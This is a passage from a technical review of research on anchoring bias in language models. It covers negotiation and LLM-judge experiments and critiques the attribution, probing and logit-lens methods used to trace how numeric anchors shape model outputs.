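The models never saw the buyer's highest acceptable price, which the researchers set 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. In one case the seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530, so the buyer's limit was $2,244. Without the tactic, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled on $2,150, a utility of 0.13 for the buyer. With the tactic, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450, which lowered the buyer's utility to −0.29.

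The tactic left buyers worse off in all four of the ordinary models that Takenami and colleagues tested, and knowing about it protected them only partly. The results for reasoning models are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests:

| Buyer | Fall in utility, buyer unaware | Fall in utility, buyer informed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
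| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ resisted the tactic better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, in both conditions. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only when it was warned about the seller's tactic. Reasoning may therefore help a buyer act on a warning more than it helps the buyer notice the anchor without one. The researchers also gave each buyer a random personality, using five standard traits from psychology, and found no significant correlation between any trait and susceptibility. All the correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

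A higher final price doesn't necessarily mean that judgement was biased. If two parties split the difference, raising the opening offer by $200 raises the price by $100, even if the buyer's valuation of the apartment hasn't changed. A seller told to open high may also concede less later.

Later negotiation studies have the same difficulty. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and that buyers paid less when they made the first offer. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the quantity in the buyer's opening offer correlated at 0.911 with the final quantity. But buyers who need more stock will ask for more and end up with more, so much of that correlation could exist without anchoring.

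### When an earlier judgement is worth following

Whether it is a bias to follow an earlier judgement depends on how much information the judgement carries. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, worked out the right amount of influence for one simple case. A source suggests an answer to a question with four options. It is right with probability *r*, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. It therefore names a given option with probability *r* if that option is correct and (1 − *r*)/3 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion should change the option's log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an option with probability *p*, by the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

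justified shift = ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

A source that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its suggestion justifies no shift. Below 25%, the suggestion is evidence against the option, so the justified shift is negative.

Guo and colleagues compared this standard with two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B. As the source's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the justified shift grows by 5.89, but the actual shift grew by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggestion even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero, and they moved slightly towards suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". They moved away from an option when a professor ruled it out, so they could use negative evidence if the prompt stated it directly. Larger models may do better, but they were too expensive to test because this method needs hundreds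 of answers per question.

In the same experiments, hints from a professor, a friend or a dog shifted the log-odds by roughly the same amount on average whether the model had originally given the option a 10% or a 90% chance. If anchors work like these hints, confident models seem to resist anchors partly because Owusu and Feldman measured shifts in probability rather than log-odds.

By this standard, the random prior scores used by Kapetanovic and colleagues deserved no weight, but the judges had no information showing that they were random. If the scores had been genuine, they would have given a judge some reason to lower its own. But a 1.0 would have been much stronger evidence of poor work than a 3.9, so GPT-4.1's similar response to both on the creative-writing answer is hard to justify.

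Another experiment from the same paper gives weaker evidence of bias. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors in C0 and 23.0% in C1, but only 11.3% when the metadata included the classifier's label. On the other 219 items, the researchers supplied a wrong label of their own, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The wrong labels did reduce accuracy, but GPT-4.1 was never shown a correct one, so the experiment left out the cases where relying on the label would have helped. Giving the classifier's labels some weight was also reasonable, because the classifier had been right on 49.7% of the 441 items, and the C0 figures imply that GPT-4.1 on its own was right on about 48.8%.

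*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests separating bias from sensible use of the anchor by testing models on questions they know to varying degrees, an experiment its authors had not yet run. Some developers already anchor judges on purpose. The method in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the judge a scored example from the same category to make its scoring more consistent. Because the example is a different piece of work, it can show what a given score means without revealing anyone's opinion of the answer being judged. Showing a judge an earlier score for the same answer is riskier when a developer plans to average several judges' scores. Even if the first score is sound, a second judge who has seen it will partly repeat it, giving the first opinion extra weight in the average.

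## Crediting the anchor among the parts of the prompt

A prompt rarely consists of an anchor alone. A comparison question combines a number with a request to compare, and Kapetanovic and colleagues could only partly separate the effect of a prior score from that of the metadata around it. Researchers use input attribution to try to divide the credit for an answer among such parts. They run the model on many versions of the prompt, each with a different selection of its parts, and record how the probability of the answer changes.

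### Prompt parts as players in a game

The usual form of input attribution comes from cooperative game theory, which covers how to split a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the prompt, such as words or sentences. Any selection of parts is a coalition, S, and its payoff, v(S), is the model's log-probability for one chosen answer when the prompt contains only those parts. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.69 means the answer is twice as likely.

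The simplest way to credit a part is to delete it from the full prompt and measure how far the payoff falls, as a control prompt does. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. If two parts do nothing separately but raise the payoff by 1 together, deleting either one loses the whole gain, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to twice the gain. Conversely, if a prompt mentions the anchor twice, deleting one mention may change nothing because the other remains, so neither gets any credit.

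Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deal with this by averaging over coalitions:

Shapley value of part *i* = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum runs over every coalition that lacks part *i*. This is equivalent to adding the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in payoff when part *i* is added. The credits of all the parts add up to the difference in payoff between the full prompt and the empty one. Naudot and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails when a model samples its answers at random, because the same coalition can then score differently each time. Reading the log-probabilities directly avoids this problem.

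Banzhaf values give every coalition the same weight:

Banzhaf value of part *i* = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over S of [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) note in *Kernel Banzhaf* that Banzhaf values tend to be more robust than Shapley values. But they don't generally add up to the total effect, so a prompt part's Banzhaf value is not its share of that effect.

If a prompt has four parts and one is the anchor, the other three can form eight coalitions: one empty, three with a single part, three with two parts, and one with all three. Shapley's formula weights each coalition of size 0 or 3 by 1/4 and each of size 1 or 2 by 1/12, while Banzhaf's weights all eight by 1/8. The empty coalition and the coalition of all three parts therefore carry half of the total weight in a Shapley value but only a quarter in a Banzhaf value.

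Suppose that the anchor is 65 and the chosen answer is "65%". If the rest of the prompt is missing, the model tends to repeat the only number it has, and adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 2.8. If any other part is present, the anchor adds just 0.4. (These figures are invented.) The two credits are:

- Shapley: 2.8/4 + 3 × 0.4/12 + 3 × 0.4/12 + 0.4/4 = 1.0
- Banzhaf: (2.8 + 7 × 0.4)/8 = 0.7

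A credit of 1.0 corresponds to making the answer 2.7 times as likely, and a credit of 0.7 to making it twice as likely. But in the full prompt, which is the only one a user would write, the anchor makes the answer 1.5 times as likely. Both credits are higher because they include the anchor's effect when the prompt is just a number.

### Word-by-word credit in CBEval

*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shapley values to the study of anchoring in language models, as part of a framework for testing several cognitive biases. Shaikh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar after a friend had guessed 750. The options were 50, 200, 800 and 1,200, and all six models chose 800. That alone is weak evidence of anchoring, because Shaikh and colleagues don't report what the models chose without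 the friend's guess.

The Shapley values are more informative, since they compare prompts with and without each word. Shaikh and colleagues could calculate them only for models that reveal their probabilities, and they kept some words in every version of the prompt to save money. For the answer 800, the option "C) 800" received the most credit and the friend's guess, "750", came second. So the guess made 800 more likely. To show that a guess pulls answers towards itself, they would also have needed to try a different one, such as 180, and check whether the credit moved to the option of 200.

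In Shaikh and colleagues' other anchoring example, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrongly answered 2 when asked how many times the letter *r* appears in "barrier". When the prompt added that a friend insisted on 4, both gave the correct answer, 3. In the second prompt, "4" had the second-highest credit for the answer 3, after the letter "r". Shaikh and colleagues call this anchoring, and the answer did move towards 4. But they also suggest that the friend's wrong number led the model to reconsider its count, which is a different process. The high credit for "4" is consistent with both explanations.

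Shaikh and colleagues liken the credits to a map of the model's attention. They also propose that anchoring depends on the exact contents of the anchor token, which attention carries directly, whereas priming relies more on associations in the MLP blocks. Their experiments use only prompts and output probabilities, so they can't test either idea.

### Four fields and 101 answers

The fullest attribution study of anchoring, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025), divides each prompt into four fields rather than single words: a scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor, which the template inserts into both the scene and the comparison question. Four fields need only 16 coalitions for each prompt and answer, few enough to calculate every credit exactly. One prompt describes a spinner that stopped at 10, asks whether the percentage of Asian countries in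 the United Nations is higher or lower than 10, and then asks for a guess. This is comparison-question anchoring, although the scene also presents the number as random.

Valencia-Clavijo asked five questions of this kind, each with anchors of 10 and 65 and again with a second pair that was also 55 points apart. The second pair went from 15 and 70 for the first question to 35 and 90 for the last, to make it less likely that a model had memorised the numbers. This gave ten comparisons between a low and a high anchor for each of six open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

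The models didn't write answers. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the log-probability of every whole percentage from "0%" to "100%", converted these 101 scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and took the weighted average:

soft expected value = sum over *i* from 0 to 100 of *i* × *p*ᵢ

The difference in soft expected value between the high-anchor and low-anchor prompts measures the behavioural effect. For the attribution, Valencia-Clavijo averaged the anchor field's credit over the 101 answers and subtracted the low-anchor average from the high-anchor average. The table summarises the ten comparisons for each model, using values from the paper's appendix.

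| Model | Median shift in expected value (points) | Comparisons with an upward shift | Median change in anchor's credit | Comparisons with rising credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 28.5 | 10 | +1.33 | 9 |
| phi-2 | 5.1 | 10 | +0.53 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.3 | 8 | +0.45 | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3 | 10 | +0.25 | 7 |
| falcon-rw-1b | 19.8 | 10 | +0.05 | 6 |
| gpt-neo-125M | 7.7 | 10 | −0.26 | 2 |

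The higher anchor raised the expected value in 58 of the 60 comparisons. Valencia-Clavijo summarizes the shift as 7.17 points, which is the median of six differences between medians. The median of the 60 separate shifts is 12.3 points.

Valencia-Clavijo also ran Tversky and Kahneman's original question about African countries but left it out of the totals, because it probably appears in the models' training data. Llama-2-7B's expected value on that question rose from 0.11% after an anchor of 10 to 62.95% after an anchor of 65. Valencia-Clavijo takes the size of this shift as a sign of contamination. That would be odd, since the human medians that a model might have memorised were 25% and 45%.

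The last step combines the two kinds of evidence into an Anchoring Bias Sensitivity Score. Gemma-2b scores highest at 9.83, followed by phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, and gpt-neo-125M scores lowest at −1.95. Valencia-Clavijo suggests, without claiming causation, that larger models may be more sensitive to anchors. Huang and colleagues' results on SynAnchors suggest the opposite, though they come from newer, instruction-tuned models.

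The first version of the paper, from November 2025, presents the credits as exact Shapley values, while the revised version uses Banzhaf values. The change seems to correct the name more than the results, because the formula labelled "Shapley" was already a plain mean over the eight coalitions. The main empirical conclusions still hold. High anchors raise estimates in all six models, and gemma-2b and gpt-neo-125M remain at opposite ends of the ranking. But unlike Shapley values, the four fields' Banzhaf values need not add up to the effect of the whole prompt, so they cannot be used to say that the anchor accounts for, say, 40% of it.

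### When the credit falls and the answer still moves

In gpt-neo-125M, a higher anchor raised the expected value in all ten comparisons but lowered the anchor's credit in eight of them. If the credit measured anchoring, it should rise when a higher anchor pulls the answer upwards. On the question about members of the European Union, for instance, replacing 10 with 65 raised the expected value from 39.7% to 49.6% and lowered the credit by 0.30.

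This happens because the credits are averaged. The credit for the answer "65%" shows whether the anchor makes that answer more likely. The average over all 101 answers shows whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, relative to anything else the model could write next, but not which percentages gain.

Suppose three answers, 10%, 40% and 65%, start out equally likely, so the expected value among the three is 38.3%. Suppose also that switching to the high anchor changes their log-probabilities by −0.9, −0.3 and +0.3, and their credits by the same amounts. The average credit falls by 0.3, but 65% is now 3.3 times as likely as 10%, and the expected value among the three rises to 48.6%. The average credit can also rise without any anchoring. If the high anchor added 1 to the log-probability of every answer, the average credit would rise by 1 and the expected value would not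 change.

GPT-2's results on French-speaking countries show that the average credit can have little to do with the answer. Replacing an anchor of 10 with 65 raised the expected value by 13.4 points, and replacing 35 with 90 raised it by 12.1. The credit rose by 0.32 in the first case and fell by 0.43 in the second.

Valencia-Clavijo reads mixed results of this kind as evidence that attribution is fragile and that the anchor's influence varies between answers. The second point is right, and the data could reveal more about it. With Shapley and Banzhaf values, the credit for a difference between two payoffs equals the difference between their credits, so subtracting the anchor's credit for "10%" from its credit for "65%" would show how far the anchor favours "65%" over "10%". Comparing answers near the anchor with answers far from it in this way would test for anchoring directly, without running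 the models again.

The significance tests for the behavioural effect have a similar flaw. Valencia-Clavijo takes the direction of each effect from the expected value, but takes the p-value from a paired t-test on the 101 changes in log-probability. This t-test again measures whether percentages in general became more or less likely. As a result, a shift of 53.3 points in Llama-2-7B is not significant, while a shift of 1.5 points in phi-2 has p < 0.01. The test also treats the 101 answers as independent observations, although whatever makes "64%" more likely will probably do the same for "65%".

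### What the sensitivity score rewards

These problems carry over into the ranking. For each comparison the score is:

score = ρ × (B × w₁ + A × w₂) + 0.15 × c

B is the shift in expected value divided by 100. A is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the change in the anchor's average credit, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the p-values and reach 1 at p = 0.001, and ρ lies between 0.5 and 1 depending on two further significance tests. The last term adds 0.15 if behaviour and attribution agree in direction and subtracts 0.15 if they disagree. A model's total is the sum over its ten comparisons.

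B and A have the same range in theory, but in practice A is much larger. A shift of 7 points gives a B of 0.07, while a doubling of attribution, which changes the credit by 0.69, gives an A of about 0.6. Even a shift of 50 points would count for less than that doubling. As a result, phi-2 ranks near the top, well above falcon-rw-1b, even though phi-2's expected values moved least of the six models and falcon-rw-1b's typical shift was almost four times as large.

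The negative score for gpt-neo-125M is also easy to misread as reversed anchoring. Valencia-Clavijo describes the three lowest-ranked models as comparatively resistant to anchoring, with weaker or reversed sensitivity, but none of their expected values moved in the reverse direction. The column of shifts is a better guide than the ranking to how strongly the models anchor.

### Prompts with pieces missing

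The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas both require answers to prompts that no one would write. If Valencia-Clavijo's template leaves a missing field blank, the coalition with only the anchor is "10." on one line and "10?" on another, and the empty coalition is a full stop and a question mark. Four of the eight comparisons behind the anchor's credit lack the request for an estimate, so the model has to score "65%" as the continuation of a text that contains no request for a percentage. Those four carry half the weight in the anchor's credit under either formula.

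Models can behave quite differently on such fragments. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that texts with important tokens erased or masked often fell outside the normal range of inputs for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, while fluent rewrites stayed within it. *LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes unstable and misleading credits to such "broken" inputs, and also fills the gaps with fluent text.

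Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the token's place in the prompt but treat its value as unknown:

attribution score = ln [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

They compute the denominator by averaging over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by each token's probability in context under the model. After "The slot machine stopped on", most of the weight would presumably go to other numbers. The score for 49 would then measure how it differs from a typical slot-machine result, and the sentence would remain intact. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on eight models and seven prompts, but not on anchoring.

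Another option is to remove fewer parts of the prompt. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, calculates Shapley values only for the image and the words of the question, and keeps the instructions and formatting in every coalition. The same approach could work for Valencia-Clavijo's prompts. The players could be the two places where the number appears, in the scene and in the comparison question. A string of Xs would replace a missing number, and every other word would stay in place. This needs only four prompts per anchor, and with two players the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical. It would also separate the effect of a random number in the scene from the effect of being asked to compare with it, which isn't possible with a single anchor field.

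### Limits that better prompts would not remove

Suppose a model estimates 27 days without an anchor and 33 days after a slot machine stops on 49. If the anchor is the only player and the estimate is the payoff, the anchor's credit is 6. The credit would be the same for a model that estimates 33 after any number and for one whose estimate rises and falls with the number, so it doesn't show whether the estimate follows the anchor.

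*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, a person who sees only such credits can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at how the output changes when an input changes.

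In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models that behave in any chosen way near the input of interest but differ further away, where the baseline lies. By adjusting the models' behaviour near the baseline, they can give an input any credit they like without changing the behaviour that the credit is supposed to describe. This is a worst case, and real models might not be so extreme. Still, on neural networks they trained on ordinary tables and images, a popular method based on Shapley values was close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. They recommend defining exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For anchoring, that means changing the number in the prompt and checking how the answer changes.

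The theorem doesn't directly cover Banzhaf values, because they aren't complete, but a result by Liu and colleagues implies a different limitation. Banzhaf values are the weights that best fit the payoffs of all the coalitions, by least squares, in an additive model where each part contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present. They are therefore less informative when that model fits the payoffs poorly.

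An additive approximation is not very accurate for transformers. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer can't represent an additive function of its tokens, apart from trivial cases. An attention head takes a weighted average of the information at different positions. If a text consists of one word repeated, that average is the same however many times the word appears, whereas an additive function would grow with each repetition. The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers use, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 also failed to learn an additive rule when Leemann and colleagues trained them on one.

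Additive credits can still help find the words that matter. When Leemann and colleagues deleted words from film reviews in order of importance, Shapley-based credits did as well on average as the method they had designed for transformers. Their own method was clearly better at the harder task of predicting how much the output would change after a deletion.

Owusu and colleagues list Valencia-Clavijo's study among the first to examine the mechanisms of anchoring, but Valencia-Clavijo, who examined no internal parts of a model, says the study supports no conclusions about mechanisms. Attribution patching, despite its similar name, does score internal parts.

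## Reading the anchor in the hidden states

Input attribution works entirely from outside the model. To look inside, a researcher can try to identify the prompt's anchor from the hidden states at each layer. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on those states. The logit lens instead uses the model's own final step to translate hidden states into scores for words.

### Training a probe on each layer

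Suppose a researcher has thousands of prompts, each containing one of six anchors: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. They run the model on every prompt and save the hidden state at one position after each layer. For each layer, they train a separate classifier to identify the anchor from the hidden state and test it on new prompts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 16.7%. If the layer 2 classifier does no better than that but the layer 7 classifier reaches 98%, the anchor has become readable somewhere between those layers.

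Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the standard form:

probabilities of the six anchors = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of six constants. Training changes only *W* and *b*, not the model itself. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once.

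A probe measures how easy information is to extract, not how much information there is. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 94% of pictures when reading the output of the first block of layers and 31% when reading the output of the last. All the information in the later layers was already in the pixels, but the network had put it into a form that a linear classifier could use.

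What a probe can show also depends on which token's hidden state it reads. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a token's identity is easiest to read from its own hidden state in the earliest layers. A probe at the position of "49" would therefore recover the number within the first few layers, but this would show only that the number was in the prompt. A probe at the last position is more informative, because the number can only get there through attention heads.

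Probes can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to read parts of speech from an older language model, ELMo, and it reached 97.2% accuracy. They then gave every word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising, and the same kind of probe reached 71.2%. A more complex probe scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random labels, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. This control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real task than its second, but the second had a larger gap between its accuracy on real and random labels.

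### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the anchor, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained separately from the model, so it may rely on information that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can detect information that doesn't help a model do its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these models could still tell past from present with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the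 models started with.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes and compared probes with activation patching in every layer. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' hidden states with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those hidden states did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet replacing a hidden state there could change the answer from 1 to 2. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the model uses the information, which only an intervention such as activation patching can test.

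### A rating written on a photograph

Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, used probes to study anchoring in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Shalankin started with 700 street photographs, 50 from each of 14 cities, and made six versions of each by overlaying the words "Rate this image as X/10", with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six models then rated the visual appeal of all 4,200 images from 0 to 10.

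The main measure of anchoring is the share of the variance in scores that the anchors explain:

η² = variation between the groups' average scores / total variation in scores

The measure of anchoring is 0 if the average score is the same for every anchor and 1 if the anchor completely determines the score. It ranged from 0.18 in Gemma-4-E4B to 0.77 in Qwen3-VL-8B. When asked for a score without any reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B gave every image marked 2, 4, 6 or 8 exactly that score. Asking models to analyse the image step by step first did not remove the effect.

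The photographs were the same for every anchor, so these results are causal evidence that the overlay changes the output. They may not all show anchoring, because "Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, and a model that answers 8 may be following it. Shalankin tried three other wordings on three of the models. "Score: X/10", which is not an instruction, had the strongest effect, so instruction-following can't be the whole explanation. "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the weakest. A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B, although Shalankin reports that models remained susceptible to every wording.

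The paper also says that anchors moved scores 2.5 times as far as severe damage to the image, but its figures don't support this. In Qwen3-VL-4B, anchors shifted scores by an average of 2.09 points and damaged images by 0.85, but the second figure averages over mild and severe damage. The heaviest blur, which made the photographs almost unrecognisable, lowered scores by 2.15 points, about as much as an anchor moved them.

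### Where the number becomes readable

Shalankin could probe only five of the models, because Qwen3-VL-8B was available only through an online service that doesn't give access to hidden states. At each layer, one probe identified the anchor and another predicted the score that the model gave the same photograph without an overlay. Shalankin calls this score visual quality, although it came from the model and no people rated the photographs.

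| Model | Layers | Anchor becomes readable (accuracy) | Anchor accuracy levels off | Score best predicted | R² for score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 33 | layer 4 (93.8%) | layer 12 | layer 16 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 43 | layer 6 (99.0%) | layer 12 | layer 29 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37 | layer 7 (98.5%) | layer 14 | layer 21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33 | layer 8 (99.8%) | layer 12 | layer 20 | 0.69 |
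| Gemma-3-4b | 36 | layer 12 (98.3%) | layer 34 | layer 34 | 0.85 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that the probe predicts. Shalankin defines the layer where the anchor becomes readable as the first with accuracy above 95%. MiniCPM's layer 4 falls just short of that threshold.

The paper's central claim about layers is that, in all five models, the layer where anchor accuracy levels off differs from the layer that best predicts quality. According to the table, this is true of four models, but in Gemma-3 both are layer 34. The claim would hold for all five if it were about the layer where the anchor first becomes readable. That layer is arguably the better marker, since Gemma-3's accuracy rose by less than two percentage points between layers 12 and 34.

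Even in that form, the result may have little to do with anchoring. The anchor is part of the input and the score is the model's output, so it would be surprising if the score were readable before the anchor. The score probes also used only photographs without an overlay, so they don't show how an anchor changes the score inside the network. One way to find out would be to train a probe on those photographs, apply it to the anchored ones, and look for the layer where its predictions start to move towards the anchor.

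An anchor can be readable in a model's hidden states without strongly influencing its answers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant model, the anchor could be read with 99.0% accuracy by layer 6, earlier than in three of the other four models, but it explained only 18% of the variance in the model's scores. The paper also doesn't specify which position its hidden states come from. If they include the part of the image that contains the text, high accuracy in early layers would be expected.

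Shalankin also measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the same photograph with and without the overlay, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In both Gemma models, the similarity exceeded 0.95 within the first two layers, which Shalankin interprets as text and image merging. In Gemma-3 it reached 0.999 at layer 15, even though the anchor was already 98.3% readable at layer 12. A tiny difference between nearly identical hidden states can therefore encode the anchor, so overall similarity is a poor measure of whether the anchor is present.

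For causal support, Shalankin cites *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026). Steinberg and Gal compared images with copies that had the text removed, found the directions in which the hidden states differed most, and erased those directions one layer at a time. In Qwen3-VL-4B, reading accuracy on everyday scenes fell most, by 69.6 percentage points, when they erased the directions at layer 18. Shalankin notes that the probe's accuracy at reading the anchor levels off slightly earlier, at layer 14, as it should if a model has to represent text before using it. But on two other sets of images, the largest drops came at layers 30 and 4, and layer 4 comes before Shalankin's probe could reliably read the anchor. Steinberg and Gal were also testing whether the model could read text, not whether a number changed its judgement.

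The experiments show that the overlay changes the models' scores, but the results for layers are correlations. Shalankin nevertheless writes in the abstract that the results "establish a causal account of visual anchoring bias", and lists combining probes with interventions as future work.

### The logit lens

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. The logit lens needs no training and covers the model's whole vocabulary. A model normally converts its hidden state into logits only after the last layer, and the lens applies the same conversion earlier:

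logits at layer *l* = *W*ᵤ × norm(hidden state at layer *l*)

*W*ᵤ is the model's unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Norm is the rescaling step just before it. The result estimates what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

Since a hidden state is a sum of contributions, researchers can also apply the lens to a single attention head or MLP block to see which tokens it promotes. This captures only the component's direct effect on the output. A head that carries the number 49 to the last position might write it in a form that only later layers can turn into an answer, and the lens could miss it. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model uses later may not appear among the top tokens.

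The lens is also unreliable in early layers. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. That paper introduces the tuned lens, which trains a translation for each layer and gave readable predictions at earlier layers. An anchor that shows up only in late layers under the ordinary lens may therefore have been present in much earlier ones.

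### GPT-2's preference for option A

*Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2025) uses the logit lens to study "anchored bias", the tendency of GPT-2 models to answer A to multiple-choice questions. Li and Gao tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on five sets of questions with two to five options. They kept only questions whose correct answer was not A. In a puzzle about three books on a shelf, the smallest model gave A a probability of 17.09% and the correct answer, B, 0.91%. When they rearranged the options so that C was correct, A got 17.16% and C got 0.41%.

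For each MLP block and attention head, they used the lens to calculate how much more it raised the logit of A than the logit of the correct letter. The strongest contributions to A came late in the network. In GPT2-Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, the strongest came from the MLP block in layer 9 and from one head each in layers 8 and 10. The MLP blocks in the last layer or two raised the logit of the correct letter relative to A, but not by enough to offset the earlier contributions.

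Li and Gao then looked inside the MLP blocks. The output of a block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP output = sum over *n* of *k*ₙ × *v*ₙ

The prompt affects the weights *k*ₙ, while the value vectors *v*ₙ stay the same for every prompt. In each model, Li and Gao found a few value vectors that strongly favoured A, and translated them into tokens with the lens. For one vector in GPT2-XL, the top tokens were "A", "A" with a space before it, and "a".

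For the main vector in GPT2-Small, the words were "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It", which are common ways to start an English sentence. The model's second choice in the book puzzle was also "The". GPT2-Small may have been starting a sentence with the word "a" rather than choosing an option. The preference for A remained when the questions and options were replaced with random words, which also fits this explanation. In all of these prompts the option labelled A came first, so the results can't distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter or the word. Reordering the labels would help to separate them.

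### Does the edit remove the bias?

To test their explanation, Li and Gao edited one value vector at a time:

new *v* = *v* − *W*ᵤ[A] + λ × *W*ᵤ[correct letter]

The edit subtracts the output vector for A and adds the one for the correct letter, multiplied by λ. The main results use λ = 8, and an appendix gives results for smaller values. The table shows the most frequently identified vector in each model. All of these questions are ones the model had wrongly answered with A, so accuracy before the edit was zero. The ranges cover the five sets of questions.

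| Model | Questions answered A | Layer of edited vector | Accuracy, λ = 8 | Accuracy, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 32.1–63.0% | 9 of 0–11 | 100% | 0–1.3% |
| GPT2-Medium | 81.5–97.4% | 20 of 0–23 | 26.9–99.4% | 0–15.6% |
| GPT2-Large | 97.6–100% | 34 of 0–35 | 96.7–100% | 34.4–99.9% |
| GPT2-XL | 17.0–98.0% | 38 of 0–47 | 94.9–100% | 4.3–41.9% |

Most of the improvement at λ = 8 came from adding the correct letter, which is part of the formula. GPT2-Small's accuracy fell from 100% to almost nothing when λ fell from 8 to 2, and λ would matter much less if subtracting A were what fixed the bias. Li and Gao report similar accuracy on held-out questions without access to the correct labels, but they don't explain how one fixed vector could favour B on one question and D on the next. It is hard to believe that removing a bias towards A would be enough for GPT2-Small to answer every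 school science question correctly.

The edit shows that changing these vectors can change the answer. To show that their original contents caused the bias, Li and Gao would need to subtract A without adding anything, and make the same edit to other vectors in the same layer for comparison.

Li and Gao also tried to correct the attention heads by swapping the attention that a head paid to A with the attention it paid to the correct letter. This made a large difference for only one of the eight heads they tested. In that head, which is in GPT2-Medium, the swap corrected 92.5% of the two-option questions but only between 1.7% and 24.3% of the questions in the other four sets. They conclude that the MLP blocks matter more than the heads. The comparison is uneven, though, because the MLP edit adds the correct letter at eight times its normal strength, while the swap only redirects existing attention.

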